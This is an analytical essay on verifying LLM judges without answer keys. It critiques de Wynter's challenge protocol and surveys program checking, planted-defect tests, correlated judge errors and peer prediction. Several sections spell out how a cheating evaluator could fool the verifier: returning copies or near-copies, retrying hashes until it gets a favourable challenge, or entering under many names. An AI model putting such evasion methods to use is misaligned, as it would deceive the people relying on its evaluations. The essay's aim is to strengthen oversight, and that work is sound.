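The proof gives a cheating evaluator a (1/4)^r probability of passing r rounds, which is too low. An evaluator can offer a match that passes only the results challenge, like 1010111010 in the worked example. The verifier picks that challenge half the time, so this evaluator passes a round with probability 1/2.

Luck could only raise a cheating evaluator's chance of passing a round, so it can't explain the further factor of 1/2 that De Wynter attributes to it. If the evaluator has probability q of passing the challenge it didn't prepare for, it passes a round with probability 1/2 + q/2, which is 3/4 when q = 1/2. The printed 1/4 looks like the second term alone, which leaves out the rounds where the evaluator gets the challenge it prepared for.

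Published theory also suggests a soundness error of 1/2 per round. *How to prove false statements? (Part 3)* explains that many cryptographic protocols follow a template of commitment, challenge and response. In one standard class of these protocols, anyone who could answer two different challenges after a single commitment must have the claimed knowledge. De Wynter similarly assumes that an evaluator able to pass both challenges knows the labelling f. *Fiat-Shamir Transformation of Multi-Round Interactive Proofs (Extended Version)* gives the soundness error of repeating a protocol in this class µ times as 1/|C|^µ, where |C| is the number of possible challenges. With two challenges and r rounds, the formula gives (1/2)^r.

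With three rounds, the error is therefore 1 in 8 instead of 1 in 64. Reducing it to one in a million takes 20 rounds per item, not 10. On the 515 West Frisian test entries, an evaluator that could always pass exactly one challenge would succeed on about 64, compared with 8 under the printed bound. The bound on the accuracy of the returned labels changes less, falling from 78.4% to 78.1% for the evaluator with 76% accuracy and a flip probability of 0.1.

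Even (1/2)^r holds only if the cheat never passes both challenges by accident, and with a coarse rubric it often will. The second rubric for binary strings has three criteria, so only eight sets of results are possible. Two random ten-digit strings have the same results about 22% of the time under that rubric, and about 14% under the first. This may partly explain why o3-mini succeeded on 28% of the strings with the wrong rubric, far above the 1.6% that the printed bound allows.

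The error rate is easier to fix than the other problems, because the verifier could run both checks on every match. In many zero-knowledge proofs it can't do this, because the answers to both challenges together would reveal the secret. That isn't a concern in the EV protocol, which, as de Wynter notes, always reveals its secrets. The verifier also doesn't need the evaluator's help to compute either check once it has x′. If it ran both, a cheat that could pass only one would fail in the first round, and the verifier wouldn't need to choose a check at random.

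### Copies and near-copies

An evaluator can pass both challenges by returning the item it received. If x′ = x, then C(x′) = C(x), and every relevant substring of x has itself as a partner. This works for any rubric, even one the evaluator hasn't read.

The proof rules this out only by assuming that x and x′ are different. The assumption is in its first lemma, which says that the two challenges are necessary and sufficient for detecting a lie. But neither the challenges nor the algorithm's printed steps check that x and x′ differ. Qwen, for example, had a success rate of about 35% in the West Frisian experiment, and it could have raised this to nearly 100% without improving any labels by returning every entry unchanged.

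A verifier can easily reject exact copies, but near-copies are harder to exclude. An evaluator could replace one first name with another in a chatbot's response, and the response would almost certainly keep the same results on all six West Frisian criteria. With binary strings, the evaluator can apply the public rubric to each candidate until one passes both checks. This takes a computer a fraction of a second, since there are only 1,024 strings of ten digits.

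The verifier could require x′ to differ from x by some minimum amount. This would make matches harder for honest evaluators to write too, and o3-mini already failed on almost half of the strings when it had to write its own.

### Knowing the rubric and knowing the label

The larger problem is that neither challenge tests the evaluator's claim to know the aggregator σ. De Wynter says that neither relies on σ or on the true label.

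Suppose two evaluators take part in the first string experiment. One correctly believes that the aggregator is a majority vote, while the other believes that a string must meet all three criteria. They give opposite labels to every string that meets exactly two criteria. But both can apply the rubric, so they can offer the same matches and will get the same success rate.

The same reasoning applies to an evaluator that knows σ perfectly and reverses every label before reporting it. If the original evaluator is right 99% of the time, the reversed one is right 1% of the time, and no check that ignores the labels can tell them apart. Adding rounds or comparing x and x′ more strictly doesn't help.

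The challenges can establish that x and x′ have the same label, but they don't support the proof's further conclusion that the evaluator knows what that label is.

An evaluator can also know the answers and still fail the challenges. An experienced reader may be able to tell a good summary from a bad one but not write a second summary that meets the same criteria. In an extreme case, de Wynter's lying decision tree could find a string with the right label and nothing more, and it almost never passed.

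De Wynter's rule that an unexplained guess should not be trusted is reasonable for someone who wants to audit reasons. But it only justifies rejecting an evaluator that has the right labels and no reasons, not accepting one that can reproduce the reasons but gets the labels wrong.

### What the verifier already has to know

To compare C(x′) with C(x), the verifier has to work out both, so it must be able to judge whether each item is in West Frisian, correct, grammatical and so on. A user who doubts the evaluator now has to trust the verifier to make these judgements, which are most of the work of labelling.

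The verifier lacks only the aggregator, which whoever wrote the rubric will often know. A verifier that knows the aggregator can label the items itself and doesn't need the evaluator. Even if the aggregator is unknown, it is only a table with one label for each possible set of results, so three criteria give 8 rows and six give 64. Under de Wynter's assumption that f = σC, one correctly labelled item per row would fill in the whole table, which is far fewer than the 500 labelled entries used to prepare the West Frisian prompts.

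In that experiment the verifier had access to the aggregator, because the prompt it shared with the evaluator included the rule that a response must score zero if any criterion scores zero. GPT-4.1 as verifier could therefore have labeled the entries itself, with the same 76.3% accuracy as GPT-4.1 as evaluator, since both were the same model.

Using one model in both roles also allows it to confirm its own mistakes. GPT-4.1 mislabelled about 24% of the entries, so it misjudged at least one criterion on at least that many. If the correct results for every paraphrase were the same as for its original, and GPT-4.1 made its mistakes on the two independently, its results for them would have matched at most about 64% of the time. The success rate of 86.2% over three rounds implies that they matched at least 84% of the time, even if every paraphrase passed the structure challenge. So GPT-4.1 probably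 repeated many of its mistakes on the paraphrase, and the verifier counted those repetitions as passes.

De Wynter replies that the method measures what the rubric specifies, and that GPT-4.1's results on labelled data had shown it to be a fairly reliable verifier. But then the evidence for trusting the verifier came from an answer key. De Wynter also points out that the algorithm is meant to calibrate an evaluator, not to label a full dataset, so a small sample may be enough. This makes it practical to use a slow but reliable verifier, such as a panel of native speakers. The panel could just as well label the sample and compare its labels with the evaluator's, which would also test the aggregator.

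### Success rates against accuracy

The published results are mixed. When the evaluator had the wrong rubric, its success rate usually fell sharply, as de Wynter predicted. Among evaluators with the right rubric, though, the success rate was a poor indicator of accuracy. On the first string dataset, the decision tree had a success rate of 100%, while o3-mini had 81% when it chose its matches and 55% when it wrote them. A user without labels who relied on these rates would pick the tree, which mislabelled about 188 of the 498 strings, over o3-mini, which labelled nearly all of them correctly.

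De Wynter interprets the tree as wrong but not lying. The user can't reach that conclusion because they don't know the tree's accuracy, and a 100% success rate doesn't show whether the labels are right.

According to de Wynter, the component that produced the tree's matches had no access to σ, so the tree's perfect score is also direct evidence that the challenges do not test the aggregator.

These figures also contradict the assumption behind the accuracy bound, which is that an evaluator fails on exactly the items it mislabels. The tree mislabelled 188 strings and failed on none of them. o3-mini mislabelled about one string and failed on about 93, even when it could choose its matches from a list. The bound therefore doesn't describe either evaluator, though it may still be correct as mathematics.

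### Which rubric the lying evaluators had

In the theory, the evaluator and verifier have the same rubric, and a lying evaluator is one that falsely claims to know the labels. But in most of the experiments, the "lying" evaluator had a different rubric from the verifier.

According to De Wynter's appendix, the five strings that o3-mini chose from came from the first dataset even when the verifier was applying the second rubric for strings. In the West Frisian experiment, the verifier always used the right rubric, whichever one the evaluator had. The low success rates in these conditions therefore show that the two rubrics didn't match.

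A real cheat would not have this handicap, since the rubric is public. The three deliberately lying versions of the decision tree come closer to the theory because they also ran on the first dataset. De Wynter describes the first as not knowing σ, but in practice it lacked the results on the total rubric. Anyone who reads "starts with a zero or contains 10101, but not both" can split that criterion into its parts. This tree's 17% success rate therefore shows what happens when an evaluator can't use part of the rubric, not what happens when it doesn't know the aggregator.

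The missing experiment would be easy to run. Someone could give o3-mini the right rubric, tell it that a string must meet all three criteria, and leave the verifier unchanged. If the objection about the aggregator is correct, o3-mini's accuracy would fall and its success rate would stay about the same.

Detecting a rubric mismatch is still useful, because LLM judges do ignore or misread their instructions. A fall from 86% to 1% would alert a user to a prompt with the wrong criteria. But the verifier computes C(x) anyway, so a more direct test would be to collect the evaluator's own criterion results and compare the two lists, with no matches or rounds.

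### A version with commitments and public randomness

Adding real cryptography to the protocol would be straightforward and would solve two problems.

Outsiders have no proof that the evaluator fixed its match and label before it saw the challenge, or that the verifier chose the challenge at random. A verifier working with the evaluator could pick the results challenge every time, and 1010111010 would then pass every round. A hostile verifier could always pick the challenge that a match fails.

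A committed version could work like this:

1. The organiser publishes the items, the rubric and the number of rounds, and names a future public random value. A randomness beacon, a service that emits unpredictable values at set times, could supply it.
2. The evaluator chooses one label per item and writes a match for every round. For each round it computes the SHA-256 hash of a fresh 128-bit salt, the item number, the round number, the label and the match. It posts all the hashes to a dated public log before the random value appears.
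3. Once the random value R is out, anyone can work out the challenges. For each item and round, they hash R together with the item number and round number. If the first bit is 0, the challenge is structure, and if it is 1, the challenge is results.
4. The evaluator opens every commitment by publishing the salt, label and match. Any commitment that it doesn't open counts as a failure.
5. The verifier runs the chosen checks and posts the outcomes to the same log.

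Three rounds on 515 items need 1,545 hashes of 32 bytes, which take up only about 49 kilobytes. Posting the matches for all rounds at once does not help a cheat. Once a match is fixed, it passes both challenges, one or neither, and the random bits are independent. A cheat that can pass only one challenge per match still survives r rounds with probability (1/2)^r.

The printed protocol asks for a new label with every new match, so an evaluator could change its label between rounds. Step 2 prevents this by requiring one label per item. The hashed message also needs an unambiguous format. If the evaluator joins the numbers together, item 1 in round 12 and item 11 in round 2 both become 112. *Fiat-Shamir in the Wild*, a survey of weaknesses in a related technique, lists ambiguous encoding among the known faults and advises that anyone must be able to decode the hashed data.

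The salted hash is useful mainly when several evaluators compete, because it stops them from copying each other's labels and matches before the deadline. A single evaluator could post everything in plain text. The random draw is optional if the verifier can run both checks. It becomes worthwhile when checking takes a lot of work, for instance when native speakers have to read the matches and only have time for some of them.

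This version would prevent changed answers and rigged challenges, and anyone could check the log to confirm that neither had occurred. It would not correct a wrong aggregator or errors in the verifier's judgement. An evaluator could still hash a near-copy of x as easily as any other match. An evaluator with the wrong aggregator would commit to its wrong labels, open them on time and pass. If GPT-4.1 mistook Dutch for West Frisian, the log would include that mistake.

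### Why the evaluator's own hash should not choose the challenge

The Fiat-Shamir transformation would make this protocol insecure, because there are only two possible challenges. In the transformation, which suits many other protocols, the prover hashes its own commitment and uses the output as the challenge. This removes the wait for a public random value and the need for an online verifier.

An evaluator whose match passes only the results challenge can retry until it gets that challenge. It draws a salt, computes its commitment and hashes the commitment to get the challenge. If the challenge is "results", it publishes the commitment. If the challenge is "structure", it discards the attempt, which nobody else sees, and tries again with a new salt. This takes two attempts per round on average, so 20 rounds take about 40 attempts.

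*Fiat-Shamir in the Wild* calls this power to restart a proof "unavoidable". How much it helps an attacker depends on the protocol. *Fiat-Shamir Transformation of Multi-Round Interactive Proofs (Extended Version)* gives repeating a small protocol round after round as an example in which the loss of security nearly reaches its theoretical maximum. That maximum is a factor of about Q^µ for an attacker that can compute Q hashes against a protocol with µ rounds.

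The protocol could instead require the evaluator to hash its matches for all 20 rounds together and take 20 challenge bits from the single output. The evaluator would then need about a million (2^20) attempts per item, which an ordinary computer can make within seconds. With the three rounds de Wynter used, it would need about eight attempts.

Hashing the matches for the whole dataset at once is stronger, but an evaluator can still cheat. An evaluator that can pass one challenge per match would normally succeed on about 64 of 515 items after three rounds. If it could make a million attempts and publish the best one, it would succeed on about 100, raising its success rate from 12.5% to roughly 20%.

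Protocols designed for the shortcut avoid this by having so many possible challenges, often around 2^128, that no one can try enough salts to get a convenient one. The EV protocol would need a much larger set of checks to do the same. A public random value that appears after the deadline solves the problem for a single entry, because the evaluator has to commit before it can learn the challenges. But an evaluator that enters under fifty names, each with different matches, could still publish only its best result, so the log has to show every entry and who made it.

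## When can a weaker party check a stronger one?

A weaker party can check a stronger one if it can recognise a right answer that it couldn't have found itself. In mathematics and computing, a verifier can build a question around an answer it already has, confirm a solution that was hard to find, or test whether many answers are consistent with each other, as correct answers must be. The No-Data Algorithm resembles these methods, but its challenges never test the labels. Judgements of quality mostly lack the structure these methods need, although a tester can still plant a known defect and see whether an LLM judge finds it.

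### Asking a question with a known answer

A standard example, from Goldreich and colleagues' paper on zero-knowledge proofs, works like the coin-toss game with squares but uses graphs, which are sets of dots with lines joining some of them. Two graphs are isomorphic if renumbering the dots of one turns it into the other.

Suppose graphs A and B have six dots each. In A, the lines form a single ring through all six dots, and in B they form two separate triangles. Both graphs have six lines, and every dot touches two of them, so simple counts don't tell them apart. The prover claims that A and B are not isomorphic, and each round goes as follows:

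1. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to choose A or B.
2. It renumbers the dots of the chosen graph at random and sends the result.
3. The prover says which graph it came from.

If the coin picks B, the verifier might send the lines 1–4, 4–6, 1–6, 2–5, 3–5 and 2–3. Dots 1, 4 and 6 form a triangle, so the prover answers B. But if A and B were the same ring with different numbering, the shuffled copy would give no information about the coin toss. The prover would have to guess, like a prover making a false claim in the game with squares.

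Anyone can compare graphs with six dots by eye. For very large graphs, nobody knows a method that is fast in every case, although an algorithm Babai announced in 2015 comes close. The verifier doesn't need such a method. It tosses a coin to choose one of the two graphs and shuffles that graph's dots, so it already knows the right reply.

The verifier has to keep each coin toss secret until the prover replies, so a public randomness beacon can't supply it. The verifier can convince outsiders that it marked the replies fairly by publishing a salted hash of each toss before the reply and revealing the toss and salt afterwards. The guarantee then holds only against provers that can't break the hash. The prover's success is evidence only about A and B, since it might do badly on other graphs.

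A tester can plant an answer by choosing it first and building the question from it. For example, the tester can multiply two large prime numbers and ask for the factors, which it already knows. Multiplying is much easier than factoring, so the tester can be far weaker than the party it tests.

Most subjects have no such shortcut, and whoever plants the answer must know how to solve the problem. *EngTrace* (Gull, Safder and colleagues, 2025) presents an engineering benchmark built from 150 templates. Each template is a small program that draws plausible values, computes the full solution and writes the question. This produces fresh questions with known answers, but an error in a template affects every question it generates. Three LLM judges passed 147 of the templates, but a majority of human experts rejected 15 of those 147 in their first round of review. The experts took six rounds to approve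 all 150.

### Solutions that are quick to confirm

Some answers can be checked without an answer key. In 1903 the mathematician Frank Nelson Cole showed that 2^67 − 1 is not prime by multiplying 193,707,721 by 761,838,257,287 on a blackboard. The factors had been very hard to find, but his audience could follow the multiplication. A completed sudoku, a timetable without clashes and a proof accepted by the Lean checker are also easier to check than to find. Benchmarks that use satisfiability and discrete-logarithm problems rely on this difference in difficulty.

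It is often harder to confirm that no solution exists than to check a proposed one. For example, there may be no short proof that every possible timetable fails, whereas a single working timetable is enough to prove that one exists.

Random checks can also save work when the answer is long. Multiplying two square tables of numbers with 1,000 rows each takes a billion multiplications by the ordinary method. In 1977 Rūsiņš Freivalds published a faster way to check a claimed product C of two tables A and B. The verifier draws a random list r of 1,000 zeros and ones, multiplies B by r, multiplies A by the result, and compares this with C times r. This takes about three million multiplications. If C contains any error, at least half of the possible lists reveal it, so a check with ten random lists misses it less than once in 1,000 tries.

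### Checking a program against its own answers

A verifier can sometimes check an untrusted party's answer by using that party's answers to other questions. Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan introduced this idea as program checking in *Designing Programs that Check Their Work* (1989). Their checker takes a program and one input, and may also run the program on other inputs. It should accept if the program is correct on every input, and reject with high probability if the program's answer to the given input is wrong.

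Suppose a program reports that graphs A and B are not isomorphic. The checker can test this with the same coin game as before, with the program as the prover. The checker shuffles one of the graphs at random and asks the program whether the result is isomorphic to A. A correct program answers yes for shuffled copies of A and no for shuffled copies of B. If A and B are isomorphic, the program has no way to determine which one was shuffled, so its answers soon fail to match the checker's choices.

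Program checking concerns one answer at a time. Self-testing, which Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld introduced in 1990, estimates how often a program is right across all its inputs. One of their tests applies to programs that should multiply by a fixed number. If P(x) is the program's answer for x, a correct program always satisfies

P(x) + P(y) = P(x + y).

The tester picks x and y at random and checks this equation without doing any multiplication itself.

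For example, suppose P should multiply by 3 and keep only the last two digits, so that P(42) is 26 instead of 126. The table compares a correct program with two bad ones. The faulty program adds 1 to its answer whenever the input ends in 7, and the doubling program multiplies by 2 instead of 3. All sums keep only the last two digits.

| Program | P(17) | P(25) | P(17) + P(25) | P(42) | Addition test | P(18) − P(17) |
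|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 51 | 75 | 26 | 26 | passes | 3 |
| Faulty | 52 | 75 | 27 | 26 | fails | 2 |
| Doubling | 34 | 50 | 84 | 84 | passes | 2 |

The faulty program is wrong on a tenth of its inputs, but it fails the addition test on a quarter of random pairs. Testing twenty random pairs would miss the fault only about 0.3% of the time.

The doubling program passes the addition test on every pair because doubling is consistent. To catch it, the tester needs an anchor, a fact about the right answer that doesn't come from the program. Here, 3 × 1 = 3 is enough. It means that P(x + 1) should exceed P(x) by 3 for every x, and the doubling program fails this test every time (last column of the table). Similarly, an evaluator with the wrong aggregator can be consistent and still give the wrong labels.

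The same structure lets the tester correct wrong answers. To find 3 × 17, it can pick a random r, say 25, and compute P(17 + 25) − P(25). This gives 26 − 75 = −49, and adding 100 gives 51. The method works for 80% of the possible values of r, even though the faulty program always gives the wrong answer for 17. The tester can repeat the calculation with different values of r and take the most common result.

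These tests assume that the program answers each question independently. If a language model sees 17, 25 and 42 in the same conversation, it can make up the first two answers and fit the third to them, so the tester has to ask each question in a separate session. A bigger obstacle for LLM judges is that nobody knows a comparable equation for quality, and the marks for two essays don't determine the mark for a third.

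### Repeating a random part of the work

Where no such equation exists, a verifier can redo part of a large computation. Karchmer, Pawelczyk and Neel (2025), in *Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution*, show how to do this for data attribution, which estimates how much each training example affects a model's output. The most direct method trains many models on random subsets of the data, including three million small image classifiers in one study they cite. Few outsiders could repeat that, but some might still have a reason to check the results, such as suppliers whom a company pays according to their data's attribution scores.

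An outsider can't check the company's scores just by training a few models and measuring how well the scores predict the models' outputs. Suppose the company halves every score to halve its payments, and the outsider measures an error of 0.22. That might be the lowest error anyone could achieve, or honest scores might have given 0.022. The outsider therefore also needs to estimate the lowest achievable error without computing the best scores itself.

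The protocol works as follows:

1. The verifier sends the prover a list of random subsets of the data, each with a random seed that fixes the training run. It secretly marks some of them for checking.
2. The prover trains a model on every subset and returns all the models together with its attribution scores.
3. The verifier retrains the marked models and rejects if any of them differ from the prover's.
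4. It uses the prover's models to estimate the lowest achievable error, and a separate batch of its own models to measure the error of the submitted scores. It accepts if the two errors are close.

For a tolerance ε, the list grows in proportion to 1/ε³, and the number of models the verifier trains grows in proportion to 1/ε². If ε is 0.1, ignoring constant factors, the prover trains about 1,000 models from the list and the verifier trains about 100 for each of its two tasks. These numbers don't depend on the number of training examples, although each training run takes longer on a larger dataset.

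If the verifier checks 100 of 1,000 models, a prover that fakes 50 of the 1,000 escapes detection less than 1% of the time, but one that fakes only ten escapes about a third of the time. Karchmer and colleagues prove that a small enough number of fakes barely changes the estimate of the lowest error, so spot-checking works here even when it misses a few.

The protocol also requires repeatable training and an exact definition of good scores. Graphics processors can produce slightly different models from the same data and seed, in which case the verifier has to compare the models' outputs and accept small differences. Good scores here are those with nearly the lowest possible mean squared error. Karchmer and colleagues argue that a cryptographic proof that the prover ran its program correctly would not be enough, because the program could have run correctly on badly chosen subsets.

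### Human judgement as a black box

In 1990 Adi Shamir proved that IP = PSPACE, which means that a fast verifier can use an interactive proof to check the answer to any problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long the computation takes. The problem must be exactly defined, so the theorem doesn't cover questions like "Is this a good summary?"

Theorists can include human judgement by treating the person as an oracle, a black box that takes questions and returns answers. A program might ask a physician 1,000 questions about a patient's records and declare the patient fit for work only if every answer is favourable. If the prover conceals a single unfavourable answer, a verifier that repeats ten randomly chosen questions will miss it 99% of the time.

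*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) cites an earlier proof that when correctness depends on an arbitrary oracle, a single prover can't always convince a verifier that does much less work than the full computation. Researchers have avoided this limit by adding assumptions. One is that the result would still hold if a few of the oracle's answers were wrong, which is similar to what makes spot-checking work for data attribution. Another is that a second, honest AI system argues against the prover.

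Their own question is about privacy. An employer may want to confirm that an employee is fit for work without seeing the medical records, and might be willing to do a lot of computation to do so. They prove that for at least one computation that relies on an oracle, no protocol can both convince the verifier and keep the confidential data hidden, even if the verifier can run for much longer than the computation itself.

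The paper illustrates the proof with drug discovery. A company claims to have a molecule that passes every laboratory test, but it wants to keep the structure secret. Testing a molecule requires submitting its structure. A cheat could pick a molecule at random, pretend it had passed every test, and otherwise behave like an honest company. The verifier would receive the same messages in both cases, so it could catch the cheat only by testing the molecule. A verifier that reliably catches cheats must therefore also test the honest company's molecule, which means learning its structure.

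The proof uses the random oracle model, in which the oracle's answers are independent random values. Real laboratory results follow patterns, so the theorem doesn't rule out private checks for any particular drug or medical assessment. The theorem holds even if the protocol only has to stop cheaters with limited computing power, and even if the verifier may learn part of the secret but not recover a complete one. It also extends to debates between two AI systems.

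If the laboratory digitally signs each test result, the company can keep the results private and prove in zero knowledge that it holds a full set of signed results that support its claim. The verifier no longer has to question the laboratory and has little work to do. Chiesa and colleagues assume only that collision-resistant hash functions exist here, meaning functions for which nobody can find two inputs with the same output. But the verifier must also trust the laboratory to sign only genuine results and to protect its signing key, and the laboratory still sees every molecule it tests. A physician's signed answer could likewise be wrong, because the signature proves only that the physician gave it.

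### Planting a defect for a judge to find

A tester can adapt the graph game to LLM judges by damaging a piece of work and asking the judge to find the damaged copy. The procedure could be:

1. The tester takes an output that it has good reason to consider sound, such as a summary of a patient's notes. It makes a second copy with one known defect, such as a dose ten times too high.
2. It tosses a coin to decide which copy comes first, and publishes a salted hash of the item number and the position of the damaged copy.
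3. The judge receives both copies, along with any source material it would have in normal use, and says which is worse.
4. The tester opens the commitment, and anyone can check whether the judge was right.

The tester doesn't need to grade the whole summary, because it knows which copy it damaged. The commitment prevents the tester from changing the key after seeing the judge's choice. Because the order is random, a judge that always picks the first copy gets only about half of the pairs right.

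With 100 pairs, a judge that guesses on every pair will get at least 60 right about 3% of the time and at least 65 right about 0.2% of the time. A score of 65 is therefore strong evidence that the judge isn't just guessing, but it is still a poor score. A judge that notices 30% of the defects and guesses on the rest will get 65 right on average, 30 by noticing the defect and 35 by luck. A tester that wants a competent judge should set the pass mark much higher.

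The test measures only how well the judge finds the kinds of defects the tester planted. If all 100 defects are wrong doses, a judge that checks numbers carefully can find all 100 and still miss every faulty diagnosis. Planting many types of defects helps, especially if the tester reports a separate score for each type, but the planted defects will never cover every mistake a model might make.

In the graph game, random renumbering removes every trace of the verifier's coin when the graphs are the same. This test has no such guarantee, because an edited text may read less smoothly than the original, and a judge could then find the damaged copy without understanding what is wrong with it. The tester can reduce this risk by making a harmless edit of similar size to the other copy. Some testing tools already include harmless changes. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) describes rewrites that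 should reverse a judge's verdict, as well as changes of format or wording that should not affect it. *MAWILE* (2026), another set of tests for LLM judges, specifies how each type of edit should affect the verdict and what validation the edit needs.

Validation can be difficult because a program can confirm that a digit has changed but not that an argument has become less convincing. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) applies a known problem from software testing here, which is that sometimes the only way to check an output is to redo the work. The tester also needs to be fairly sure that the original was sound, because if the dose in the summary was already wrong, changing it could correct it.

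### What judges miss

Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, planted errors in medical answers to test grading by rubric. OpenAI's o3 answered questions from three medical benchmarks, and another model then inserted one error into each answer without using the rubrics. There were 13 types of error, including wrong doses, missed contraindications and advice to wait when a patient needed urgent care. An LLM grader then scored the original and altered answers separately, using the benchmark's own rubric.

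The two answers often got the same score. The rubrics worked best when a criterion checked a specific fact, and worst on errors their writers couldn't have anticipated. In one illustration, a dose a hundred times too high barely changed the score. A better grader can't fix this alone, because even a perfect application of the rubric will miss the error if no criterion concerns the dose. Adding criteria for known types of error and checking facts against retrieved sources both helped, but both also flagged some of the original answers.

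Twelve clinical reviewers examined 117 of the altered answers, two to each answer. In 80.3% of the reviews, the reviewer judged that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment. The two reviewers agreed on only 69.2% of the answers. Planted defects are therefore not always serious, which affects how to read a judge's score. If 20 of 100 defects make no real difference, a judge that is right about the other 80 and guesses on those 20 will average 90.

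Farrow and colleagues also cite FBI, a 2024 study in which LLM judges missed planted drops in quality more than half the time. Newer judges still have trouble with some defects. In the EngTrace study, Gull and colleagues planted 60 misstated rules or formulas in correct engineering solutions without changing any numbers. Each judge saw the altered and original steps separately, and got credit only if it flagged the altered one but not the original. None of the four judges labelled more than about a third of the misstatements as errors. When a vaguer label, "other", was also counted, the best result was 33 out of 60.

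Human experts did much better on a different set of planted defects. Fifteen engineers reviewed the benchmark's templates, which had been mixed with four defective ones for each branch of engineering, and every engineer rejected all four in their branch. Defects in templates may be easier to spot than a misstated rule in a finished solution, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

A judge's score also depends on what material it is given. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, used errors that human annotators had found in real outputs instead of planting their own. In one case, a user asked how much it costs to add a second floor to a house, and an assistant replied that the passages it had retrieved didn't say, although one of them gave a price range. A judge given only the answer found nothing wrong in three separate attempts, but it flagged the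 answer when it was also given the passages.

On a larger dataset, showing three judges the source material raised their balanced accuracy from 0.565–0.587 to 0.775–0.795, where guessing gives 0.5. A test with planted defects should therefore give the judge the same material it will have in real use. Otherwise, a judge could pass the test with the source and then miss the same errors in real use without it.

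A judge may also miss mistakes that it would make itself. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026) describes a leading model that praised a bug in a task about intervals. When this model tried to solve the task itself, it succeeded in only one of three attempts, and its answers contained versions of the same mistake. A weaker model, which was smaller and cheaper, solved the task all three times and was also harder to fool as a judge. Three attempts are too few to say much about either model.

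The probe took only twelve calls per judge and cost about 15 pence for the larger model. A similar probe could help a tester choose which defects to plant by showing which mistakes a judge makes in its own work. But the researchers could recognise those mistakes only because they had hidden checks for each task, which served as an answer key.

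## Can agreement, consistency or criticism replace an answer key?

Agreement, consistency and criticism can each find some mistakes without an answer key, but none fully replaces one. They compare an evaluator with other evaluators, with itself or with a critic, so they miss any mistake that both sides of the comparison make. This happens often because language models share many of their mistakes. A judge can also solve the task itself before marking anyone else's answer, which works very well when the judge can do the task but can make its marking worse when it can't.

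### Majority votes and shared errors

Suppose three judges each choose between two labels, label 80% of items correctly, and make their mistakes independently. All three are right on 51.2% of items and exactly two are right on another 38.4%, so the majority is right on 89.6%. When all three agree, they are right 98.5% of the time.

If the three judges instead make exactly the same mistakes, they agree on every item, but the majority is still right only 80% of the time. A user without an answer key would probably trust this panel more than the independent one, which is unanimous on only 52% of items.

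Real models fall in between. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the three wrong options. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

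A standard formula converts shared errors into an effective number of independent judges. For n judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ (0 for unrelated errors, 1 for identical ones), it is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine judges from seven model families on whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct label was the one chosen by the majority of 100 human annotators. The average correlation between judges was 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Their majority vote was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, compared with a predicted 94% for independent judges of the same accuracy. All nine gave the same label on 319 items, and 29 of those labels were wrong.

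Kohli deliberately included many items on which the annotators disagreed, so some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings. But the problem extends beyond such items. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured a correlation of 0.56 among GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of answers from a standard test set. By the formula, these three judges from different companies are equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. Ten judges built from smaller open models were equivalent to about 3.5.

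The effective number measures how much separate evidence the votes contain, but a panel with a higher number can be less accurate. The three frontier judges were 93.3% accurate by majority vote. A mixed panel of six frontier and five open models had an effective number of 3.8 but was 91.5% accurate, because the weaker judges sometimes outvoted the stronger ones.

Calculating ρ requires labels that show which verdicts are errors. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples for this. The need for labels supports de Wynter's objection that nobody can interpret a panel's agreement without labelled data.

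Labels are also necessary for finding the best judge. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a user without the answer key couldn't tell which one. More sophisticated ways of combining votes also helped little in Kohli's tests, closing at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy predicted for independent judges, even with access to the correct labels.

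Better aggregation helps when a minority of judges fail badly. *ROPOLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) considers failures such as a judge whose malformed output the scoring software records as zero. If three judges give an answer 8, 7 and 0, the average is 5 but the median is 7. *ROPOLL* uses a version of the median that handles several scores at once, such as accuracy and clarity. The error stays bounded only while fewer than half of the judges fail, so the method does not protect against a mistake that most of them share.

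### Paying for informative agreement

Peer prediction rewards a judge when its report helps to predict what another judge will report. This is meant to make honesty the best strategy when nobody can check the reports. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser introduced the method in 2005 for human reviewers.

Paying judges just to agree would not work. Suppose 90% of summaries are good, and two judges each classify any summary correctly 80% of the time, independently of each other. If one judge finds a defect, there is still a 62% chance that the other will call the summary good, since most summaries are good and the first judge may be mistaken. A judge paid for matching would therefore earn more on average by not reporting the defect.

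Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use a scoring rule that avoids this. A separate model, called the expert, estimates the probability of the other judge's report twice, first without seeing this judge's report and then after seeing it. The judge's score is

log P(other's report, given own report) − log P(other's report).

In the example, the expert initially estimates a 26% chance that the other judge will say "bad". This rises to 38% if the first judge says "bad" and falls to 22% if it says "good". The table shows the scores, calculated with base-2 logarithms, for a judge that has found a defect.

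| Judge's report | Score if the other says "bad" | Score if the other says "good" | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Bad" (honest) | +0.57 | −0.27 | +0.05 |
| "Good" (dishonest) | −0.27 | +0.08 | −0.05 |

The honest report does better on average because agreement on an uncommon label earns much more than agreement on a common one.

The general theorem assumes that the judges and the expert share beliefs about how likely each combination of opinions is. Honest reporting is then an equilibrium, meaning that no judge gains by lying while the others are honest, and no other equilibrium has a higher payoff. Qiu and colleagues call this assumption unrealistic and prove an approximate version of the theorem for large, varied groups of judges and experts. Neither version guarantees that honest judges are correct.

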